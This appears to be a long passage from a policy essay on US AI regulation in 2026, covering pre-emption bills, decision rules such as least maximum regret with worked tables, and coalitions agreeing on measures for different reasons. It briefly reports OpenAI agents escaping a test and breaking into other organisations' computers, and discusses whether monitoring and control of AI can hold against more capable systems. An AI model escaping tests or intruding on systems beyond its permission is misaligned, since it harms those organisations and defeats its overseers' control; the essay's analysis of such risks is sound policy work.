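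On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of Congress's version of the bargain. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay for independent compliance checks twice a year. In return, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline is too broad, since the draft exempted state laws on how people use or deploy AI.

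Even so, the draft would have removed some protections against present harms. Roll Call reported that it would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Gebru and colleagues had asked for both training data disclosure and labels on synthetic media in 2023. The draft would also have displaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized".

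Three more proposals followed in the next six months. Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, saying that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). In November Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act.

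| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, rules on what states buy |
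| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Laws on frontier AI, and state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety laws and others that the draft exempts |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one |

The first three proposals mainly gave up state rules on frontier safety, so a bad deal would have done the most harm to frontier safety, the aim it was supposed to serve. Hashim pointed out that Anthropic's draft would have displaced the state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then have strengthened the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

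State consumer protections were still at some risk, because the line between developing and deploying a system is hard to draw. Suppose a state requires the maker of a hiring tool to test it for bias before selling it. The maker could argue that this rule regulates development and is therefore void, while the state would argue that it regulates hiring. The exemptions in the July bill strengthen the state's case, but a judge who read "developer" broadly could still side with the maker. A vote for frontier audits could therefore also end a civil rights protection, and legislators might not know this until a court ruled.

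Some advocates for work on advanced AI did not support the bargain, although they were supposed to benefit from it. When the June draft came out, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on AI safety, called the displacement of state laws a "generational mistake". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed displacing state laws, partly because they do more for child safety and consumer protection. Both organisations also had reasons of their own to keep state frontier laws.

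As of 4 December 2026, none of the three main frontier bills in Congress would displace stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revision uses floor pre-emption, in which federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. None of the bills has passed, Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and Democrats take over the House in January. If floor pre-emption survives, Congress can set a frontier-safety standard without giving up stronger state protections.

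Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. If a state requires incident reports within three days but only when a person is hurt, while the federal law allows fifteen days but also covers near misses, each is stronger in one respect. A court could also accept the administration's arguments in its lawsuits, or the FTC's theory, before Congress votes on any bill.

### Fixes that work only on weaker systems

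A measure can also serve both aims for a while and then stop serving one. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay uses phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords, to show why defence is better than restriction. Trying to stop AI models from writing persuasive emails would hinder honest users. Filtering incoming mail, blocking malicious sites and training staff works better. These defences reduce fraud now and would also reduce AI-written fraud.

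A filter is a good defence partly because it has no aims of its own. As filters improve, a company might replace its filter with an AI agent that reads every message, follows links to check them and locks accounts that look compromised. The agent would catch more fraud, but it could also read all the company's correspondence and lock people out, so the company would have to trust it. The AI Futures Project makes this point by comparing ordinary computer security with espionage, where an agency has to worry that its own staff may be working for the enemy. It considers controls such as monitoring and auditing valuable while AI is near human level, because they give people time to find something better, but it doubts that they will work against much more capable systems.

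Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". What happened in 2026 counts against that view, because OpenAI's agents, which were far short of superintelligence, escaped a test and broke into other organisations' computers. But OpenAI was running the Medicare agent without the safeguards of its public models, so the break-ins may be better evidence that companies failed to use controls than that controls cannot work.

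A company is right to install a mail filter this year, whether the aim is to reduce present harms or to prepare for advanced AI. The danger is that its managers will later take ten years of successful filtering as evidence that they can safely give a much more capable agent control of the accounts.

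## How to test whether a measure is worth having under either view

A mail filter is easy to defend because it is cheap and reduces fraud however far AI advances. Most proposals work much better in one future than in another, and legislators can't tell from forecasts which future to plan for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a standing panel of AI experts' forecasts from that spring for artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that does happen, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance of it by 2039 and a 25 percent chance of it after 2065. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the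 OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and that the OECD thinks current evidence can't rule out any of them.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text warning of extinction, a manifesto for faster AI development and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute DAIR. It concludes that such narratives tend to treat AI's course as fixed, which narrows the range of policies people consider. Three texts are a small sample, but a legislator who hears all three positions still needs a way to compare measures without first deciding who is right.

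### Four rules for choosing

Each rule below requires filling in a table with a row for each measure and a column for each future. Each cell holds V(m, s), the value of measure m in future s compared with doing nothing, after subtracting the measure's costs. In the formulas, p is the chance of fast AI progress.

- Dominance: prefer measure A to measure B if V(A, s) ≥ V(B, s) in every future and V(A, s) > V(B, s) in at least one.
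- Expected value: choose the measure with the highest (1 − p) × V(m, slow) + p × V(m, fast).
- Least maximum regret: regret(m, s) = the highest value that any available measure achieves in s − V(m, s). Find the largest regret for each measure, then choose the measure for which it is smallest.
- No-regret: accept a measure if V(m, slow) > 0, meaning that it is worth its cost even if the feared future, here fast progress, never comes.

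Dominance doesn't require probabilities and is hard to dispute. But it is seldom enough to choose between serious proposals, because each usually does best in some future.

Calculating expected value requires a figure for p. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can supply one for AI catastrophe. A well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, or from a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Huw Price's reply is to defend rough estimates. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, summarise theorems that support a more formal reply. Anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had assigned a probability to each future, so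 a legislator who refuses to name a probability may be relying on one anyway.

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed least maximum regret around 1950. It avoids a fault in the simpler rule of choosing the measure with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose a disaster happens in one future whatever the government does. Under the simpler rule, the government would choose the measure that made that disaster very slightly smaller, even if another measure did far more good in every other future. Regret compares measures only within the same future, so damage that nobody can prevent cancels out. Anderson and Zachary tried both rules on random problems with two futures and three options, with costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was modestly lower under least maximum regret (0.329) than under the worst-outcome rule (0.343). *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a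 survey of methods in climate economics, also describes the worst-outcome rule as often too conservative.

Analysts have proposed using least maximum regret for problems such as flood defence and waste management. It appeals to officials partly because a fixed procedure without probabilities protects them from the suspicion that they favoured one company.

"No-regret" is a much weaker test, though it sounds similar, because a measure can pass it while achieving far less than another would have. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term for three of their four categories of resilience policy: protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press; building capacity through research funding, transparency duties and technical expertise in government; and providing direct protection through measures such as early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. They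 do not apply it to the fourth category, which includes the open model releases they would pursue only cautiously. More generally, they want policies that stay "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

### A worked example

All the values in this example are illustrative. A legislature has time for one of three measures:

- Bias testing is a narrow rule on a present harm. It makes companies test hiring software for discrimination.
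- A frontier licence controls only the most capable models, by requiring permission to train them.
- Reporting and evaluation combines a duty to report serious AI incidents with a government team that can test AI systems of any kind.

| Measure | Value if slow | Value if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Frontier licence | −1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
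| Reporting and evaluation | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No measure dominates another. Bias testing passes the no-regret test, as does reporting and evaluation. The licence fails because it costs developers money and prevents very little harm if progress is slow.

The best measure in each future is worth 8 if progress is slow and 10 if it is fast. Reporting and evaluation falls short of these values by 3 and 4, while bias testing and the licence each fall 9 short in one of the futures. Reporting and evaluation therefore has the smallest maximum regret, even though it is not the best measure in either future.

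If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected values are 8 − 7p for bias testing, −1 + 11p for the licence and 5 + p for reporting and evaluation. Reporting and evaluation beats bias testing when p is above 0.375 and beats the licence when p is below 0.6. When p is 0.5, it scores 5.5 and the other two score 4.5 each.

Forecasts fall below or above the range from 0.375 to 0.6, depending on what counts as fast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate one lies in between. According to *Introducing LEAP*, experts who considered similar scenarios in 2025 gave on average a 23 percent chance that the rapid one would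 best match reality in 2030 and a 28 percent chance that the slow one would.

If only the rapid scenario counts as fast, p is 0.23 and bias testing has the highest expected value. If the moderate scenario also counts, p rises to 0.72 and the licence has the highest expected value. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4 percent, which also favours the licence, but only narrowly. Reporting and evaluation does not have the highest expected value at any of these probabilities.

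These forecasts are probably too low now. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts had raised their estimates of AI's impact by the spring of 2026. That May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success, close to what the median expert had expected for the end of the year.

### When people disagree about the stakes

Suppose a second legislator accepts every value in the slow column but thinks fast progress would put ten times as much at risk. The fast-progress values become 10 for bias testing, 100 for the licence and 60 for reporting and evaluation.

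| | Original values | Fast-progress values times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret, bias testing | 9 | 90 |
| Maximum regret, frontier licence | 9 | 9 |
| Maximum regret, reporting and evaluation | 4 | 40 |
| Choice by least maximum regret | Reporting and evaluation | Frontier licence |
| Values of p at which reporting and evaluation has the highest expected value | 0.375 to 0.6 | About 0.06 to 0.13 |

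A multiplier smaller than ten would give the same result. The licence does badly only when progress is slow, so its maximum regret stays at 9 however high the stakes of fast progress are. Once the multiplier reaches 1, the maximum regret for reporting and evaluation is 4 times the multiplier, so it exceeds 9 when the multiplier is above 2.25. With a multiplier below one third, bias testing has the lowest maximum regret.

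Expected value has the same problem. Even if the two legislators agree that p is 0.23, the first should choose bias testing and the second should choose the licence. The table doesn't settle their disagreement about how bad fast progress would be, because each legislator enters different numbers in one column. Choosing the measure with the least maximum regret doesn't help them either. It needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on those same numbers.

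Some evidence suggests that experts disagree more about AI's stakes than about its speed. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. They asked about growth and employment, so disagreement about catastrophe may have different sources.

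People who accept the same forecasts can also reach very different estimates of what is at stake if they count different harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 1.5 times as much. The median estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050 was 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress, five times as high. Counting catastrophe instead of cybercrime therefore more than triples the importance of the rapid-progress scenario relative to the slow one. In the worked example, that would change the choice from reporting and evaluation to the licence.

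### Robust decision-making

Governments face more than two possible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a method called robust decision-making for conditions of deep uncertainty. In these conditions, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. A strategy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the parties' different values.

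Analysts first list the possible actions, the uncertain factors, the ways of judging success and how these are related. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy. People propose a strategy, have the computer search for futures in which it does much worse than the best alternative, then revise it and repeat the search. Analysts keep doubtful futures at first, because leaving out one that matters is worse than including one that turns out to be impossible.

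Lempert and colleagues took the idea of regret from Savage, but they look for small regret across many futures rather than relying only on the worst case. They calculate regret separately for each set of values, so the test would include the second legislator's multiplication by ten from the start. At the end, decision-makers should know which futures and values they have treated as unimportant by choosing a strategy. For instance, a legislator who chooses reporting and evaluation because it has the smallest maximum regret has set aside the view that the stakes of fast progress are more than 2.25 times those in the original table.

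They also describe relative regret, which divides regret by the best value available in that future. Missing out on $100 then matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. In the example, reporting and evaluation has the lowest maximum relative regret of the three, at 0.4. Multiplying the fast-progress values by ten doesn't change this result, because the ten cancels out in the division. But a legislator who believes the stakes are ten times higher has no reason to accept a calculation that removes that difference.

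*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision-making for frontier AI. Policymakers who start from a forecast tend either to get stuck because they can't agree on it or to make plans that fail when it proves wrong. British officials can already use the five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which deliberately gives no probabilities. Progress slows in two of them, but security measures contain most harms in "Slow Burn" and struggle to contain many of them in "Open Frontier". Treating slow progress as a single case would hide that difference, which could easily change the value of an incident-reporting duty.

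The result also depends on which scenarios planners choose. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing a very few scenarios just as arbitrarily, because only a few determine the result.

Adding a proposal that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose an analyst adds a ban on frontier training to the original table, worth −12 if progress is slow and 20 if it is fast. The ban loses because its maximum regret is 20. But the best available value under fast progress is now 20, which raises the maximum regret of reporting and evaluation to 14 and that of the licence only to 10. The licence now wins, so an advocate for it could get this result by asking the analyst to include the ban. Ranking measures by expected value avoids this problem, because adding a row doesn't change the other measures' scores.

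Anderson and Zachary discuss one improvement, using whatever agreement on probabilities exists. People who can't agree on a number may still agree on a range. If everyone accepted the original values and thought p lay between 0.4 and 0.55, reporting and evaluation would have the highest expected value throughout that range.

### RAND's classification and the cost of being unprepared

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) sorts policies by how much they depend on a timeline for AGI. Language models drafted most of the report under the direction of human researchers.

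| Type of policy | Examples | Timeline it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Technical expertise in government, ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends, forums for international coordination | None |
| Timeline-contingent | Aggressive near-term safety requirements | Short |
| Timeline-contingent | Waiting to see before adjusting workforce policy | Long |

The robust policies all build the ability to find things out or to coordinate, and none of them forbids developers to do anything. Sarma and colleagues argue that this is why the policies last, since expertise and evaluation stay useful even if a quite different kind of AI replaces today's. Their classification is a judgement, because they do not calculate regrets. They ask decision-makers who adopt a timeline-contingent policy to state the assumption behind it and to reassess it as evidence comes in.

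People often argue that governments should plan for transformative AI to arrive early because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the country has only paid early for evaluators, technical staff and monitoring that it can use anyway.

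One argument against giving short timelines too much weight is that over-preparation also does harm, which is harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for a present one. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and barriers to open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly designed rules may hinder defensive uses of AI. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken to an extreme, the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much could justify almost any level of spending.

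Sarma and colleagues respond by favouring measures that have value in either case. The worked example helps explain why the original argument is persuasive for some measures and not for others. The argument depends on a government that prepared too early still having something useful. If progress is slow, reporting and evaluation is worth 5 but the frontier licence is worth −1, so the claim that early preparation is never wasted does not support a licence.

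The RAND report applies the asymmetry to security, recommending that policies be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines because being surprised by a dangerous capability would be much worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. On jobs, it allows governments to wait for observed effects before acting, but recommends that they build retraining capacity and stronger unemployment insurance in advance, since these take years of legislative and administrative work.

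### Objections to robust measures

A weak measure can pass a no-regret test, but choosing the measure with the least maximum regret can rule it out. A resolution condemning AI harms, worth 0.1 in either future, would pass the first test. It would fail the second because it falls 7.9 short of the best measure if progress is slow and 9.9 short if progress is fast. In climate research, minimising maximum regret has led to more ambitious policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derived candidate policies from 100 model structures in the published literature, tested each across the whole set, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. AI policy has no comparable stock of models, so anyone using the method there has to rely much more on judgement.

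The political version of the objection is harder to answer. Mengesha points out that robustness benefits many people a little, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, limit deployment or pay for standby capacity. They have good reason to resist. As one would expect, California's SB 53 kept its disclosure rules but lost its audits. A measure can be called "robust" because it survived negotiation, and it may have survived because it required little of anyone.

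Compromise between the two camps is an unreliable alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is unlikely to work because of conflicts like the one over open-weight models. In the example, spending half the effort on bias testing and half on the licence would yield 3.5 if progress is slow and 5.5 if it is fast, assuming that half the effort gives half the value. Reporting and evaluation does better in both futures because it funds work that is useful at either speed, whereas the compromise always spends half its effort on the wrong measure.

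A second objection is that robust measures may mature too late. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect human-level AI by 2029 at the latest, and Sarma and colleagues concede that on such timelines many of the preparations they describe "may not mature in time". Suppose fast progress arrives when the government's testing team is only half built, so that reporting and evaluation is worth 3 in that future instead of 6. Its maximum regret rises to 7, which is still the lowest of the three measures. But no value of p now gives it the highest expected value, so a legislator who followed least maximum regret would choose a measure that no forecast could justify. At an even chance, for example, it scores 4, against 4.5 for each of the others.

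Sarma and colleagues reply that governments should begin immediately and give priority to whatever they can carry out quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that because very capable AI might arrive before 2030, developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if timelines turn out to be short. A government could likewise start receiving incident reports while still recruiting specialists to test models. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because someone who is confident that very capable AI will arrive within two years has good reason to prefer a control that takes effect now, and to accept that it would be a mistake if progress were slow.

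Choosing a robust measure can also mean forgoing a more valuable one. If progress is slow, choosing reporting and evaluation over bias testing gives up 3 points of value, and job applicants would bear much of that loss. The no-regret test misses this loss because it compares a measure only with doing nothing. Calculating regret captures it, but only if the table includes the forgone measure. If an analyst leaves out bias testing, reporting and evaluation will appear to have no regret under slow progress. The value of 5 also assumes continued funding. Mengesha warns that without it, monitoring systems decay into periodic check-ins that provide no early warning.

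### Five questions to ask of any measure

Few legislators have the staff to build a model with a million scenarios, and a table of invented numbers can look more precise than it is. They can still get much of the benefit by asking the same five questions of every proposal:

1. **What is it worth if AI progress is slow?** Count the present harm it would prevent, subtract its costs, and compare the result with what the same money, staff and votes could achieve elsewhere.
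2. **What is it worth if progress is fast?** Ask whether it would be ready in time and would still work on much more capable systems. Write down how large a loss the answer assumes, since people who otherwise agree may differ most on this.
3. **Could it do harm in either case?** A licence might entrench a few large companies if progress is slow. An open release might put a dangerous capability beyond recall if progress is fast.
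4. **Can anyone enforce it now?** Name the agency, its legal powers, and the staff and access it already has. If the answer is that a future body will do it, the measure is worth nothing until that body exists.
5. **What does it leave behind for reuse?** A ban on one product may leave very little once the product disappears. Trained inspectors, a legal right of access to AI systems and years of incident records would still be useful to a government that faced a danger nobody had in mind when the law passed.

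## Agreeing on measures while disagreeing about reasons

Two legislators can answer those five questions differently and still vote for the same bill. Suppose the bill would require companies to report serious AI incidents. One legislator wants the reports because they would show which chatbots are harming teenagers. The other expects them to contain the first signs that developers are losing control of their most capable systems. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why.

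### Sunstein's idea

The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed it in lectures at Harvard, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), and then in a law review article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He wanted to explain how courts function when judges disagree deeply about what is just. Judges have many cases to decide and little time, and they have to keep working together. So they look for a result they can all accept and a narrow reason for it, and they argue about larger principles only if they can't decide the case otherwise. People outside court also support the same law for different reasons. For example, one person may support protecting endangered species out of a duty to nature, and another because some obscure plant might yield a medicine.

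Sunstein described three kinds of agreement that leave something unsettled. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| People agree on | They still disagree about | Sunstein's example | An example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Racial equality, but not affirmative action | AI should be safe |
| A mid-level principle | Both the theory behind it and particular cases | Government may not discriminate by race, but perhaps may segregate a prison when tensions are severe | Developers must take reasonable care |
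| A particular result and a narrow rule for it | The theory behind it | A 60 mph speed limit applies to a particular driver | Developers must report stolen model weights within 15 days |

Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular results, but he recognised that vaguer agreements are useful too. American legislators were often able to create large regulatory agencies only because they agreed that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", without agreeing on what those phrases meant. People who had taken no part in the agreement then had to decide what they meant. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004) quotes a passage in which Sunstein conceded that such agreements can also hide how much people disagree about actual cases.

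Each of the two legislators in the incident-reporting example would support the duty without the other, and neither has given anything up. In a compromise, by contrast, each side accepts something it doesn't want. For example, campaigners who want audits every three months and companies that want none might settle on one a year, which neither side thinks is the right interval. The legislators also haven't reached a consensus in the usual sense, because their reasons differ.

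A more closely related idea is the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and moral outlooks each find their own grounds for the same basic principles of justice. Sunstein explained that Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions, while Sunstein himself was interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can agree on particulars. The difference matters for AI policy because almost everyone already accepts abstractions such as "safe and fair AI", but that agreement has not settled what any legislature should enact.

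### Conditions and precedents

In 2021 two AI governance researchers proposed using incompletely theorized agreements to bring together people concerned with near-term and long-term AI issues. They set two conditions. The underlying disagreement has to look intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to work through it. Both sides also have to want to address the same urgent practical problem.

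They drew on the history of other technologies to argue that divided experts lose influence. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over nanotechnology turned the field into a caricature, and its researchers missed a chance to work with politicians on developing it responsibly. Biologists had done better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for experiments with recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a common set of concrete policy goals and stayed in touch with Soviet colleagues. They helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

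These cases are better evidence for unity than for agreement without shared reasons. The scientists who opposed missile defences largely shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so they agreed on much of the reasoning as well as the policy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the two researchers also mentioned, is a better example of agreement without shared reasons. Its drafters came from countries with very different religions and political systems, and they agreed on a list of rights without agreeing where rights come from.

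For AI, the proposal suggested four areas where the two groups might cooperate: setting norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limiting military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from opaque systems that shape what they see and believe. The dispute over open-weight models complicates cooperation on the first, because people disagree there about the measure as well as the reasons.

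The two researchers acknowledged that such an agreement has limits. Because it skips the underlying argument, nobody knows in advance which development in AI will break it. It is a stopgap, and signing one too early can end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. The researchers thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on vague principles, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, because it would discourage debate about principles without producing any policy. They therefore recommended agreeing only on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

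### The joint statement of November 2025

Two widely read and apparently incompatible accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

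Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was also there, wrote a first draft of what the two teams had in common, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, came out that November. It has eleven points, about half of them forecasts. The six writers agreed on these policies, among others:

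- Governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and developers should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent safety researchers should have a legal safe harbour.
- Governments should build the technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models.
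- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement in AI capabilities that a company is keeping secret.

The last item is the clearest case of agreement without shared reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect such an acceleration once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, including a shortage of real-world data, to prevent it, so they are asking governments to watch for something they think unlikely. All of them believe that if it happened in secret, nobody outside the company could oversee it.

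The agreement stops at what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. Both teams think nobody has solved alignment and that developers need other ways to control their systems, but they disagree about how long those controls will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Less predictably, the *AI 2027* team thinks it may eventually make sense to give AI important responsibilities, once developers have rigorously shown that it is safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for people.

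Stating this boundary openly avoids one of the problems identified in 2021, because each team knows roughly which development would end the agreement. But the statement doesn't cover what should happen if an auditor finds a dangerous model, or whether developers may publish its weights.

Some of its forecasts soon looked outdated. The writers expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, less than a year after the forecast, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, with no human input. The writers also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, until strong AGI arrived. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A third forecast,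 that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, is still open, though the *AI 2027* team agreed to it "only barely". Kokotajlo's median estimate at the time was 2030.

None of the policies depended on these forecasts, so neither team had to withdraw its support when the forecasts failed. This is one reason to agree on measures and leave theories out. But the six writers gave up very little by signing the statement, because they didn't have to fit their list into a bill or choose which item to drop when a senator objected.

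### The September 2026 letter

Campaign groups faced that choice the following year, when senators were drafting an AI bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

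The signatories were an unusual mix. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed, along with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's media use, and the Institute for Family Studies, which studies marriage and family life. The Future of Life Institute, Kokotajlo and the Center for AI Safety's political arm also signed, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years.

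They described three demands as a minimum. The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI. Independent evaluation of models should be mandatory. Federal law should set a floor that states can exceed, so that Congress doesn't replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

The demand for a floor probably helped hold the group together. Groups worried about catastrophe want to keep state laws on frontier models, and consumer and family groups want to keep state laws on chatbots and children. A single clause protects both sets of laws, so each side can support it without caring about the other's laws.

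But the signatories also endorsed a reason, which an incompletely theorized agreement doesn't require. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A similar claim about extinction had divided people who work on AI in 2023. Consumer Reports endorsed such a claim in 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The letter also gives reasons that would appeal to someone who doubts the existential risk, such as companies releasing products that endanger their users.

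The signatories wrote that whistleblower protections and further safety requirements for children's chatbots deserve attention, but they left both out of their minimum demands. Common Sense Media therefore signed a list that omitted one of its main concerns, so the letter is also partly a compromise. The signatories didn't mention discrimination, liability or open-weight models, and they didn't specify which systems count as "advanced" or which agency would set the standards.

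A letter sent three months earlier suggests that it is easier to agree on what to oppose. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) urged congressional leaders to reject a draft bill, while granting that parts of it were worthwhile. The copy published by Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, lists the AI Now Institute, the digital rights group Access Now, trade unions and arts organisations among the signatories. Common Cause and Common Sense Media signed both letters, but AI Now and Access Now did not sign the September one. They may have objected to its contents, or nobody may have asked them.

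That same week, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, explained its position in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a response by its director, Evan Greer, to AI company leaders who were calling for a pause in development. Greer thought the public should distrust the executives but believe them about the danger, and wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. Greer also said lawmakers should act "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players".

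Greer and the September signatories thus agree on much of the reason for regulating but might still disagree about the measure. A government rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would in effect ban open releases of any model it covered, because nobody can recall published weights. Some groups worried about catastrophe would welcome that ban, but it would breach both of Greer's conditions. The September letter doesn't show whether its signatories would support such a rule.

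### How separate the researchers remain

Advocates can sign the same letter without having worked together, but writing a test that satisfies both a biosecurity specialist and an expert on discrimination requires people who understand both fields. There is evidence that the fields are still fairly separate.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They could link 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers through a chain of co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels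 at random.

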